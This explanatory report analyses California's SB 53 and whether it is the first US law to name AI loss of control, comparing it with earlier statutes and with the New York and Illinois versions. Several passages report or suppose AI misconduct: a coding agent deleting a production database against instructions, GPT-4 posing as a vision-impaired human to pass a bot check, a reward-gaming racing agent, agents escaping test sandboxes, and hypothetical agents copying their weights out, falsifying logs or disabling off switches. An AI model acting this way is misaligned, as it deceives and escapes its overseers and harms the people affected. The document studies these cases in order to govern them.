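# Is California's SB 53 the First US Law to Name AI Loss of Control?

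## What does SB 53 say about AI escaping human control?

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a California statute on the safety of the most powerful AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires companies that train such models to report certain dangerous events to the state, and the largest of them must also publish how they manage the risk of catastrophe. The risks it lists include a model escaping the control of the people who built it or use it. Whether it was the first US law to name that risk depends partly on its exact wording, which is more complicated than the phrase "loss of control" suggests.

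Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system, but definitions differ on how hard it must be to regain control. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", a definition quoted in full in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025). The International AI Safety Report, a survey of the science by an international group of experts, uses a stricter definition. Its 2026 edition, as quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), reserves the term for cases where "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding agent that wiped a company's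 production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. This counts as loss of control under the European definition but not under that of the Safety Report's 2025 edition, which the playbook used. That edition required "no clear path to regaining control", and people easily regained control of the agent.

### Who the act covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places duties on "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which had over $500 million in revenue the previous year, affiliates included. They must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. They must summarize their risk assessments when they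 release a new model. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of the risks from models used inside the company, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule.

Every frontier developer, large or not, must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

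None of this forbids a company from building or releasing anything. The full text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, lists penalties of up to $1 million per violation for failing to publish or report, making misleading statements or breaking one's own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for them. The penalty section names only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that hides an incident breaks the law but faces no civil penalty under that section.

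### The five passages

SB 53's plainest reference to loss of control is in Section 1, the part of the act with the least legal force. Section 1 is a list of findings, which the Legislature did not add to any of California's codes. Section 1(j) cites "concern" that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks through malicious use and through malfunction, "including artificial intelligence-enabled hacking, biological attacks, and loss of control". The finding sets no threshold because it imposes no duty. A court could use it to interpret the rest of the act, but nobody can violate it.

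Section 22757.11(c)(1) of the Business and Professions Code defines catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident in which more than 50 people die or suffer serious injuries, or property damage exceeds $1 billion. A frontier model must contribute materially to that harm, and the risk must be both foreseeable and material. The incident must also be of a listed kind, and item (C) on the list is a model "Evading the control of its frontier developer or user." The definition imposes no duties by itself, but nearly every duty in the act depends on it, including the framework, the summaries at release, the internal-use assessments, and the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A large developer therefore has to plan for a model evading control only if that could foreseeably lead to harm on this scale.

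Item (B) on the same list is easy to confuse with evasion, which is item (C). Item (B) covers a model that, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. An agent that a criminal leaves to extort hospitals unsupervised fits (B) even if it follows its user's instructions exactly. An agent that manages a power grid, disables its own off switch and blacks out a region fits (C), whether or not the blackout resembles any crime on the list. A model that escapes and then starts hacking fits both.

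Section 22757.11(d) lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Item (3) is "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". Developers must report these incidents, so the phrase "loss of control" itself has legal consequences here. The threshold is far lower than for catastrophic risk, because one injured person is enough and the injury need not be serious. Property damage alone, however large, does not qualify under this item.

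Item (4) is the only kind of incident that a developer must report before any harm has occurred, which is why *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) uses it to illustrate how much can depend on a single clause. The model must use deceptive techniques against the developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, and it must do so outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". A developer therefore doesn't have to report deception that it finds in a test designed to elicit it. It is less clear whether the exception covers a test of something else, such as hacking skill, and this became a practical question when AI agents broke out of test environments in 2026. The deception must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", so the thresholds of 50 casualties and a billion dollars still matter, but as a measure of the harm that might have followed.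 The clause doesn't cover a model that deceives only its user, or one that escapes without deceiving anyone.

The last passage, Section 22757.12(a)(10), covers routine planning and applies even if no incident has occurred. A large developer's framework must describe how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, including "risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". Internal use matters because the most serious risks may emerge well before deployment, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 11 September. The same analysis notes that the bill sets no particular standard and requires a developer only to explain whether and how it deals with the risk. Once the explanation is public, however, the company can be penalized for departing from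 it.

The act's whistleblower provisions, in the Labor Code, repeat the evasion and loss-of-control wording but refer to "foundation models" in general. An employee responsible for incident risk at a frontier developer can therefore report concerns about a model below the computing threshold.

### The missing definitions

The act defines twelve terms, including "affiliate" and "property", but not "loss of control", "control" or "evading". Every year the Department of Technology must review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" and recommend updates, but it does not have to review the others, so the annual review will not necessarily add the missing definitions. The research literature has a similar gap. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) finds that earlier works discuss how people might lose control but do not define control itself. Stix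 and colleagues also looked at aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries, and found no definition there that would transfer to AI.

The choice of definition matters a good deal for the injury clause, item (3). Under the European definition, an agent that disregards its instructions once and injures someone has caused a reportable incident. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) goes further, treating control as lost once developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behavior. Under the Safety Report's definition, the injury is reportable only if regaining control of the agent proves extremely costly or impossible.

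The strict reading fits poorly with a threshold of a single injury. The legislative record also weighs against it. Under the heading "Loss of control", the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described two AI systems that nobody had trouble stopping. One was a boat-racing program that drove in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. The other was OpenAI's GPT-4, which in a test told a hired worker that it was a vision-impaired human to get past a check for bots. California courts consult committee analyses when a statute's words are unclear, but are not bound by them.

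"Evading" looks narrower than "loss of control". Barrett and colleagues distinguish active loss of control, in which the system's behavior undermines control, from passive loss of control, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. A company that hands its decisions to a model and stops checking them has arguably lost control of the model, but it would be odd to say the model evaded control.

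### Three invented cases

Barrett and colleagues also report a view that losing control of an AI is a harm regardless of its consequences. SB 53 does not adopt that view, and a few hypothetical cases show where this makes a difference.

Suppose an agent at a large developer copies its own weights, the numerical parameters that make up the model, to a server outside the company. Engineers find the copy and delete it before anyone is harmed. In ordinary speech, the model escaped. But item (3) and item (1), which covers the exfiltration of model weights, do not apply, because both require a death or bodily injury. Item (4) applies only if the agent deceived the developer, for example by falsifying its logs, and the episode demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. If the agent merely used a connection that someone had left open, the company does not have to file an incident report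 with the state. It may still have broken its own framework, and if it reassesses its internal risks afterwards, it must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary.

Suppose an escaped agent gets into a hospital's systems and changes a drug dose, and one patient is injured. This still falls far short of a catastrophic risk, but it is a critical safety incident under item (3). The developer has 15 days to report it, or 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A company wanting to avoid the report could deny that the episode amounted to loss of control, for the reasons above, or argue that the nurse who gave the dose caused the injury.

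In the third case, an escaped agent causes $1.2 billion in damage and injures nobody. Because the damage is over the threshold and the model was evading control, the harm is the "materialization of a catastrophic risk", which item (2) makes reportable if the risk was foreseeable and material beforehand. A fall in share value does not count as property damage under the act, so $900 million in ruined equipment and data plus $300 million in lost share value would fall short. Twelve separate break-ins at $100 million each might also fall short, because the damage must arise from a single incident. For reporting purposes, an escape that destroys $900 million of property without injuring anyone is treated the same as the harmless copy on the outside server. Even at $1.2 billion, the act requires a report but does not make anyone pay for the damage, leaving liability to other law.

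### How the wording took shape

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had tried a stronger bill the year before. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) passed both houses in August 2024, but Newsom vetoed it. Neither its findings nor its definitions contain the phrase "loss of control", but several provisions dealt with models acting autonomously. Its "critical harms" included mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage, from a model that acted with "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that would be a crime for a person. Developers would have had to report a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", or the "escape of the model weights", if the event demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. They would also have needed the ability to shut a model down completely. Loss of control did come up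 in the debate over the bill, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* quoted a warning about "the loss of control of autonomous AI systems potentially resulting in human extinction".

The phrase "loss of control" came into SB 53 from the experts whom Newsom convened around the time of the veto. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., June 2025) classed loss of control as a malfunction risk, in which a model does harm while no human overseer is directly controlling it. It listed loss of control among the risks with unclear but growing evidence, alongside AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and large-scale effects on the labor market. Both the classification and the assessment of the evidence came from the first International AI Safety Report. Section 1(j) of SB 53 lists hacking, biological attacks and loss of control in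 the same order, but omits the labor market. The experts took no position on any bill, and they described the deceptive behavior found in tests as "currently benign".

By July 2025 the bill contained both of its key phrases. The table compares SB 1047 and the final act with the draft of 8 July, as summarized in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 16 July.

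| | SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | SB 53, draft of 8 July 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-harm threshold | Mass casualties or $500 million | More than 100 people or $1 billion | More than 50 people or $1 billion |
| Autonomous crime | "Limited" human oversight | "Limited" human intervention | "No meaningful" human oversight |
| Evading control | Not listed | A "dangerous capability" | A route to catastrophic risk |
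| Loss of control as a reportable incident | Not listed under that name | With death, injury or damage to money or property | With death or bodily injury |
| Exfiltration or escape of model weights | Reportable if it raises the risk of critical harm | Always reportable | Reportable only with death or bodily injury |
| Deceiving the developer | Not listed | Reportable outside evaluations designed to elicit it | Must also show materially increased catastrophic risk |

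The September amendments merged the list of dangerous capabilities into the definition of catastrophic risk. The final text requires the harm to come from an incident in which a model is actually evading control, whereas the July text addressed whether a model had the capacity to do so. The final text also halved the casualty threshold, which broadened the definition of catastrophe, but nearly every other change narrowed the act, especially its incident clauses. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said that the narrowing was meant to address opponents' concerns and that it limited certain categories of incident to those that actually result in harm. Under the July text, the agent that copied itself to an outside server would have been reportable as soon as its weights left the company.

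## Did any earlier US law name the risk?

People called SB 53 a first as soon as Newsom signed it, but not for its wording on loss of control. The Hill quoted him praising "the first-in-the-nation frontier AI safety legislation". The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* calls it the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI safety and transparency, and Wharton's *SB 53* calls it the country's first statute "focused squarely on AI safety". In *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (2025), Singer and Phillips-Robins note that only a few of the many state AI bills address potentially catastrophic risks, and that SB 53 was the first of these to become law. Scott Singer was a lead writer of the expert report that supplied the phrase "loss of control".

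Nobody appears to have published the narrower claim that SB 53 is the first US law to name loss of control. The Future of Privacy Forum, Wharton, and Singer and Phillips-Robins all include evasion of control among the risks the act covers. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) lists "loss of control" by name. None of them says whether the item is new.

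Even if SB 53 is the first frontier AI law, Congress might have mentioned loss of control years earlier in another law, such as a defense act. If no earlier bill on catastrophic AI risk became law, any earlier mention must be in a law that is mainly about something else. That leaves many laws to check. According to Wharton, 38 states passed more than 100 AI-related laws in the year around SB 53's signing, most of them on consumer protection and bias.

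### What would count

An earlier law counts as a predecessor only if Congress or a state legislature enacted it before 29 September 2025 and it mentions AI escaping human control as a risk. The wording can vary, since SB 53 itself uses both "evading the control" and "loss of control". A rule that a person must approve some decision is not enough by itself, because legislators can want a human decision-maker for accountability or fairness without supposing that AI might escape human control.

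The test rules out SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, and New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed before SB 53 but the governor signed after it. Four enacted provisions come closer to meeting it.

### The nearest statutes

The earliest is the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which became law on 23 December 2022. It directs the Secretary of Homeland Security to coordinate an assessment of risks that could set back or end human civilization. The act's examples of such threats, in the U.S. Code, include pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid impacts and "intentional or accidental threats arising from the use and development of emerging technologies". Those technologies presumably include AI, and an accidental threat could well be a loss of control over an AI system. But the definition doesn't mention AI, and it would fit an engineered virus just as well. The bill that senators introduced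 that June, the U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), already contained the same phrase, so Congress did not remove a reference to AI from the original definition.

The act also requires a report to Congress with a comprehensive list of potential threats, however unlikely. Officials could name loss of control of AI in that list, but the risk would then be named in an agency's report, not in the statute.

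Congress mentioned AI in two sections of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2025, the yearly defense policy law, enacted in December 2024. One of them, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, makes it US policy that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. These include the principle of "requiring positive human actions" to carry out a President's decision on using nuclear weapons, so no weapon should be launched unless a person acts to launch it.

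Of the four, Section 1638 has the best case for being an earlier mention, but it protects a human role in one decision and does not mention a system getting out of control. It is meant to prevent something fairly close to what Barrett and colleagues call passive loss of control, a lapse in human oversight. The section merely states a policy and a "sense of Congress", but that does not rule it out, because SB 53's own finding on loss of control imposes no duties either. However, the risk Congress described is that the country's "most critical strategic assets can be compromised". An AI system acting outside its operators' control could do that, but so could a faulty early-warning program or an enemy who tampered with the software.

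Section 225 of the same act is further from naming loss of control. According to ETO AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 225*, it directs a Pentagon council on AI to identify models that might endanger national security "if accessed by an adversary of the United States", and to develop strategies for keeping such countries from using them without authorization. The danger it addresses comes from the people who get hold of a model, even if the model obeys them perfectly. Section 225 would not cover a model that escaped but was of no use to any foreign government.

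Montana came closer than Congress to naming the risk. Its Right to Compute Act, which Governor Greg Gianforte signed on 16 April 2025, mostly restrains regulation by letting the state limit the private ownership or use of computing resources only where it has a compelling reason and a narrowly tailored rule. The bill also dealt with AI systems that run critical infrastructure such as power plants and water systems. According to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025), the original version required operators to be able to disable the system's control over the facility and "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time". Legislators removed that requirement before the bill passed. The history of the bill's title, at the end of the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), shows that "a risk management policy" replaced "shutdown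 capabilities".

The enacted version still requires the operator to write a reasonable risk management policy after deploying the system and to base it on a recognized framework. An operator might decide to cover loss of control in that policy, but the act does not mention it. The preamble acknowledges industry leaders' concern that some uses of powerful computing "may pose a high risk to public health and safety", but does not specify the kind of risk. Even the deleted clause would have been a debatable predecessor, because it required an off switch without naming the danger, and the need for one could arise from an ordinary malfunction or a hacker.

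### Texts that were not statutes

The clearest earlier mention is in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued on 30 October 2023, almost two years before SB 53. Section 3(k) defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a large, general AI model that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. It gave three examples: making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks; and allowing "the evasion of human control or oversight" by deceiving people or obscuring what was going on.

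That clause could refer to evasion by the model itself or by a person using the model to hide from supervisors. Section 4.2 of the order also required companies to report the results of tests for "the possibility for self-replication or propagation", which suggests its drafters had the model itself in mind. CNAS (2023), a security think tank, read the three examples as three potential national security risks.

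The order's wording is close to SB 53's, although neither text contains the other's exact phrase. Both include evading control on a short list with weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. Both also use a threshold of 10^26 computing operations, which the order applied to its reporting duties until the Secretary of Commerce set another. The order addressed what a model was capable of, whereas SB 53 requires a foreseeable risk of mass harm. The order also covered only evasion through deception or obfuscation. Item (C) of SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk has no such limit, so a model that evaded control just by acting faster than its operators could respond could fall under it.

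Executive Order 14110 therefore fails the test only because no legislature passed it. That difference matters because a new president can cancel an executive order with a signature. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records that President Trump did so on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148. That was eight months before Newsom signed SB 53. While the earlier order was in force, however, it directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from developers under the Defense Production Act, an existing statute, so a company lawyer in 2024 would have had good reason to call it law.

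California's own legislature had touched on the subject even earlier, in 2018, when it adopted ACR 215, a resolution supporting the 23 Asilomar AI Principles. Researchers and other experts had drawn up the principles at a conference in Asilomar, California, the year before. One principle holds that people should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems. Another calls for strict safety and control measures on systems designed to improve or copy themselves. The California Legislature's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) endorses them as "guiding values" for AI development and public policy. The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) reports that the Senate vote was unanimous. The resolution was filed with the Secretary of State on 7 September 2018. As a concurrent resolution, it expresses the opinion of the two houses, doesn't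 go to the governor for signature, and isn't legally binding.

### A near miss after SB 53

The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 became law on 18 December 2025, eleven weeks after SB 53. Section 1535, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), created a Pentagon steering committee on advanced AI, including systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". The committee must assess how such systems would affect commanders' oversight of missions and "the capability for humans to override artificial intelligence", and it must propose guardrails that keep appropriate human decision-making "to the extent practical". Its report to Congress is due by 31 January 2027, and the section expires at the end of that year.

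Section 1535 came after SB 53, so it is not a predecessor. If Congress had passed it a year earlier, it would have been a harder case than the nuclear provision, because being able to override an AI system is nearly the same as controlling it. Even so, the section tasks the committee with studying a safeguard and does not list that safeguard's failure as a risk, so California's wording is more direct.

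The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI named loss of control in July 2025, more than two months before SB 53 became law.

| Text | Date | Enacted statute? | Mentions AI? | Mentions AI escaping human control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACR 215 (California) | 7 September 2018 | No, a resolution | Yes | Only through the principles it endorses |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act | 23 December 2022 | Yes | No, only "emerging technologies" | No |
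| Executive Order 14110 | 30 October 2023 | No, and revoked in January 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| FY2025 defense act, Section 225 | December 2024 | Yes | Yes | No, the risk is access by adversaries |
| FY2025 defense act, Section 1638 | December 2024 | Yes | Yes | No, it protects human action in nuclear decisions |
| Right to Compute Act (Montana) | 16 April 2025 | Yes | Yes | No, legislators cut the clause on human control |
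| SB 53 (California) | 29 September 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| FY2026 defense act, Section 1535 | 18 December 2025 | Yes, but too late | Yes | Not as a risk; it covers the ability to override AI |

### How far a negative can be checked

These are the nearest known candidates, but there could be others. Ruling that out would mean reading every US law that deals with AI. The best shortcut is the AGORA archive, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) maintains. When the archive launched in July 2024, *Introducing AGORA* described its coverage as especially thorough for federal laws and regulations enacted between 2020 and 2023.

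Researchers at the MIT AI Risk Initiative, working with CSET, have sorted the archive by type of risk. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* explains that they compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and had it classify more than 950 documents. The collection has since grown to more than 1,000. For each of 24 risks, a document scores 1 if it doesn't mention the risk, 2 if it mentions the risk in a few sentences at most, and 3 if it sets out explicit measures, typically in a paragraph or more.

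In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) counted how many of 684 federal documents from January 2020 to 20 January 2026 mention various categories of AI risk. The category closest to loss of control is "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", which includes systems that use deception to seek power or spread copies of themselves. It appears in 38 documents, about 6%, and only 10 of those reached the top score. By comparison, 332 documents mention weaknesses in the security of AI systems. References to loss of control might also be counted under dangerous capabilities, which 123 documents mention, or under loss of human agency, which includes handing key decisions to AI and appears in 64.

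So the idea was rare in federal documents, but any of those 38 could in theory be an earlier law that named the risk. The figures can't rule this out, because Hung and colleagues count proposed and enacted documents together, and their period runs almost four months past the signing of SB 53. They also leave out state law, so their count includes neither Montana's act nor SB 53 itself.

The classifications are also rough. The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that the language model tends to find coverage of a risk where a document merely uses the language of governance. In a search for a missing statute, these false matches are less harmful than omissions, because a reader can open a false match and dismiss it but would not see a statute the model overlooked. Nobody knows how often the model overlooks one. If the six test documents resembled the federal collection, in which about one document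 in eighteen mentions AI pursuing its own goals, there is roughly a 70% chance that none of the six mentioned it. In that case, the test could not have measured whether the model recognizes the risk when it is there. A systematic validation study was still under way when the initiative published its *MIT AI Governance Map*, which is based on the archive as it stood on 23 March 2026.

AGORA's labels also need checking. In 2023 California legislators proposed a second resolution supporting the Asilomar principles, ACR 96, which ETO AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023) marks as enacted on 30 November 2024. But the legislative history in Plural Policy's *ACR 96* (2023) shows that the Assembly adopted the resolution by 74 votes to none and the Senate sent it to a committee in August 2023, with no later action recorded. The date AGORA gives is the day California's two-year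 legislative session ended, when unfinished measures lapse. A search of AGORA for enacted texts would therefore return at least one that never passed.

A more thorough check is possible with the document view in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, which can be filtered by risk and by legislative status. A reader could pull out the enacted documents in the three relevant categories, discard those enacted after SB 53 and read the rest. Nobody appears to have published such a check. It would nearly settle the question for federal laws since 2020, but it would settle much less for state laws, since MultiState was tracking 986 state AI bills in the spring of 2025, or for older and more general laws, which AGORA largely leaves out. If an earlier mention has gone unnoticed, it is most likely in a state law or an older, more general one, perhaps as a single clause in an act about something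 else.

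## How have commentators and later lawmakers read the wording?

Few commentators have looked closely at SB 53's wording on control. Most only mention it in a list of the act's risks, and several replace the statutory phrase "evading the control" with the more familiar "loss of control". Lawmakers have paid more attention. New York and Illinois copied the clauses almost word for word, and members of Congress have written several versions of their own.

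Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, treat the wording as evidence that loss of control has become a policy subject in both the US and Europe. They say that SB 53, the European code of practice and a US Senate bill all oblige developers to "assess and mitigate" the threat. This overstates what SB 53 requires. A large developer must describe its mitigations and then follow that description, but the act sets no minimum for them.

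They also warn that without an agreed definition, people may raise false alarms over minor episodes and make the risk look speculative. Their lowest category of event, "deviation", covers harm that people can contain fairly easily. If an agent changed one patient's drug dose and engineers promptly switched it off, that would probably be a deviation. Under SB 53, a California developer might still have to report it to the state as a loss of control, which could add to the problem of false alarms.

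*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, lists weapons, autonomous crime and "loss of control" as the three routes to catastrophic risk. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, uses the same shorthand. The shorthand makes the definition look broader than it is, because the statute's word "evading" probably leaves out passive loss of control. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, written before Newsom signed the bill, keeps the statutory phrase. It presents incident reports as a way for governments to step in before a loss of control escalates into catastrophe, but under SB 53 a loss of control is reportable as such only once it has killed or injured someone.

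### Do the words change anything?

The argument that the evasion clause matters legally rests on the duties attached to the definition of catastrophic risk. Because that definition includes evading control, a large developer has to publish how it assesses this possibility and summarize the results when it releases a new model. It also can't mislead people about the risk. If a company announced that its models could never escape oversight and cause a disaster, while its own tests suggested otherwise, the Attorney General could seek a penalty unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Without the evasion clause, the company could argue that a statement about escape was not a statement about catastrophic risk.

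The clause also helps determine which warnings the whistleblower provisions protect. According to the LessWrong explainer, covered employees can go to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager if they reasonably believe the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The act therefore protects an engineer who reasonably fears that a model could escape control and cause a regional blackout. The Center for AI Safety notes that older California law already protects any employee who reports a violation of law, so the new provision matters most when there is a real danger but the company has broken no law.

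Commenters under the LessWrong post disagreed about the act's ban on misleading statements. One argued that it gives companies a reason to keep quiet about catastrophic risk, particularly in interviews and blog posts. Another, tlevin, replied that companies cannot stay silent because the act makes them publish their frameworks and risk assessments. Both points hold, since the act requires a formal account of the risk but may discourage informal remarks, which are sometimes more revealing.

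Americans for Responsible Innovation, by contrast, argues in a paper against using SB 53 as a model for federal law. Its main objection is that SB 53 does not require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it discovers in a model already in use. A company could also publish a framework that amounts to doing "essentially nothing", or drop an inconvenient commitment by updating the document. It must publicly justify any material change, but nobody has to approve the change. Nobody routinely checks whether companies keep their promises either, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, calling the regime "foundational but limited".

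Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, a San Francisco Public Press article, that legislators weakened the law after lobbying by the tech industry and traded away safety and liability provisions. On control, the biggest loss since SB 1047 was the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely. SB 53 names the danger of a model evading control but omits this requirement, the most obvious safeguard against it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, critics had called the requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development.

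The two camps largely agree on what the act requires but disagree about how useful disclosure is. That probably depends on how specific each company's framework is. The state can penalize a developer for skipping specific tests or responses that its framework commits to, but a vague framework gives the Attorney General very little to enforce.

### Is the risk too speculative to legislate on?

Opponents of these laws have more often called them burdensome than speculative. The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI* quotes a draft Trump administration executive order that calls SB 53 a "burdensome disclosure and reporting law". The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, listed New York's version among the ten worst kinds of state AI policy, objecting to its paperwork and unclear reporting requirements.

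The objection that the danger is imaginary was more prominent in the debate over SB 1047. Eight California members of Congress asked Newsom to veto that bill, arguing that it focused on "hypothetical existential risks" and neglected demonstrable ones such as misinformation and discrimination. Senator Wiener called this "bad-faith whataboutism". The New Republic points out that California already has laws on deceptive election material, deepfakes and discrimination in hiring. That answers the charge of neglect, but it doesn't show that loss of control is a serious risk.

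Supporters have argued in two ways that the risk is real. *What They Are Saying*, a September 2025 press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, quotes the finding by Newsom's experts that evidence for loss of control concerns had grown in the few months since their March draft report. The Daily Herald reported that Representative Daniel Didech, the House sponsor of Illinois's bill, said the harms it covers were not theoretical and compared AI with cars, electricity and air travel. The comparison is weaker than the evidence, because cars and aircraft had killed people before governments wrote most of the safety rules for them. But SB 53 requires less than those rules do. A company that considers the risk remote can publish its reasons and carry on, so legislating too early would do fairly little harm.

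### Common misreadings

Some widely available summaries misstate the control clauses. The Future of Privacy Forum lists loss of control as reportable when it causes "injury or major property damage", but the enacted clause covers only death or bodily injury. On the Forum's reading, developers would have to report an escaped agent that destroyed $900 million of property without hurting anyone. The mistake may come from the July 2025 draft, which included damage to money or property.

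The same summary lists evading control as a separate catastrophic risk, alongside mass casualties. Under the statute, every type of catastrophic risk, including evasion, must involve mass casualties or a billion dollars in property damage.

Senator Wiener's press release gives "loss of model control" as an example of an incident that companies must report within 15 days, but leaves out the injury condition. Its example for the deception clause is a model that developers catch, "during routine testing", lying about how well its safeguards work. They must report the lie if it materially increases the risk of catastrophe. Wiener's office evidently thought that the exception for evaluations designed to elicit deception did not cover every test, although a court would give a press release little weight.

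The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine makes a smaller error in *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). It says the Legislature was concerned that large models "have" capabilities that pose catastrophic risks, including loss of control. The finding in AGORA's copy of the text is that advanced systems "could have" such capabilities if developers are careless.

The New Republic's reading is the furthest from the text. It describes the evasion clause as a worry about a model going "semi-sentient", but nothing in the act depends on sentience, and a non-sentient program could still disable its off switch. The article also connects the clause to the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after months of conversation with ChatGPT. His family is suing OpenAI, which says he misused the product, and the article suggests that the company is in effect arguing that ChatGPT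 evaded its control. But one death is far below the threshold for catastrophic risk, and a user misusing a model is different from a model evading control. The injury clause fits the case better because it covers a single death, but someone would still have to show that OpenAI had lost control of the model and that this caused the death.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature used nearly the same phrase before SB 53 became law. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, passed in June 2025. It required large developers to describe how they would test whether a model could "evade the control of its large developer or user" in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. Critical harm had to come from a weapon of mass destruction or from a model doing something that would be a crime if a person did it, so evasion was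 not itself a route to critical harm. A June 2025 release from the bill's sponsor on the New York State Senate website quoted the International AI Safety Report's warning about "society losing control over general-purpose AI".

The June text did not use the phrase "loss of control", but its reporting duties covered more such incidents than SB 53's. Like SB 1047, it listed a model acting autonomously without a user's request, the escape of model weights, and the critical failure of technical or administrative controls. Developers had 72 hours to report any of these events that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, whether or not anyone was hurt. The bill also barred them from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

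Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes to it, and signed the amendment containing them on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The amendment, as published by the New York State Senate, replaces the whole original article with one built on SB 53. The new article adds the phrase "loss of control" but removes much of the duty to report escapes that hurt nobody. In the earlier example, an agent copies its weights to an outside server through a connection someone left open. The June text would have required the developer to report this if it showed an increased risk of critical harm. The amended act, like California's, would require a report only if the agent injured someone or deceived the company.

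The findings in the text published by the New York State Assembly (2026) repeat California's concern about catastrophic risks but omit its examples of hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. But New York requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" its risks, including models that circumvent oversight, while California requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" them.

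Illinois followed with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. It reproduces California's evasion, injury and deception clauses. Like the amended RAISE Act, it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its framework and audit duties start a year later. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers.

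| | California, SB 53 | New York, June 2025 text | New York, as amended | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evading control | A route to catastrophic risk | A possibility that tests must examine | As in California | As in California |
| Loss of control as an incident | With death or bodily injury | Not under that name; covers unrequested autonomous behavior that shows increased risk | As in California | As in California |
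| Escape or exfiltration of weights | With death or bodily injury | If it shows increased risk | As in California | As in California |
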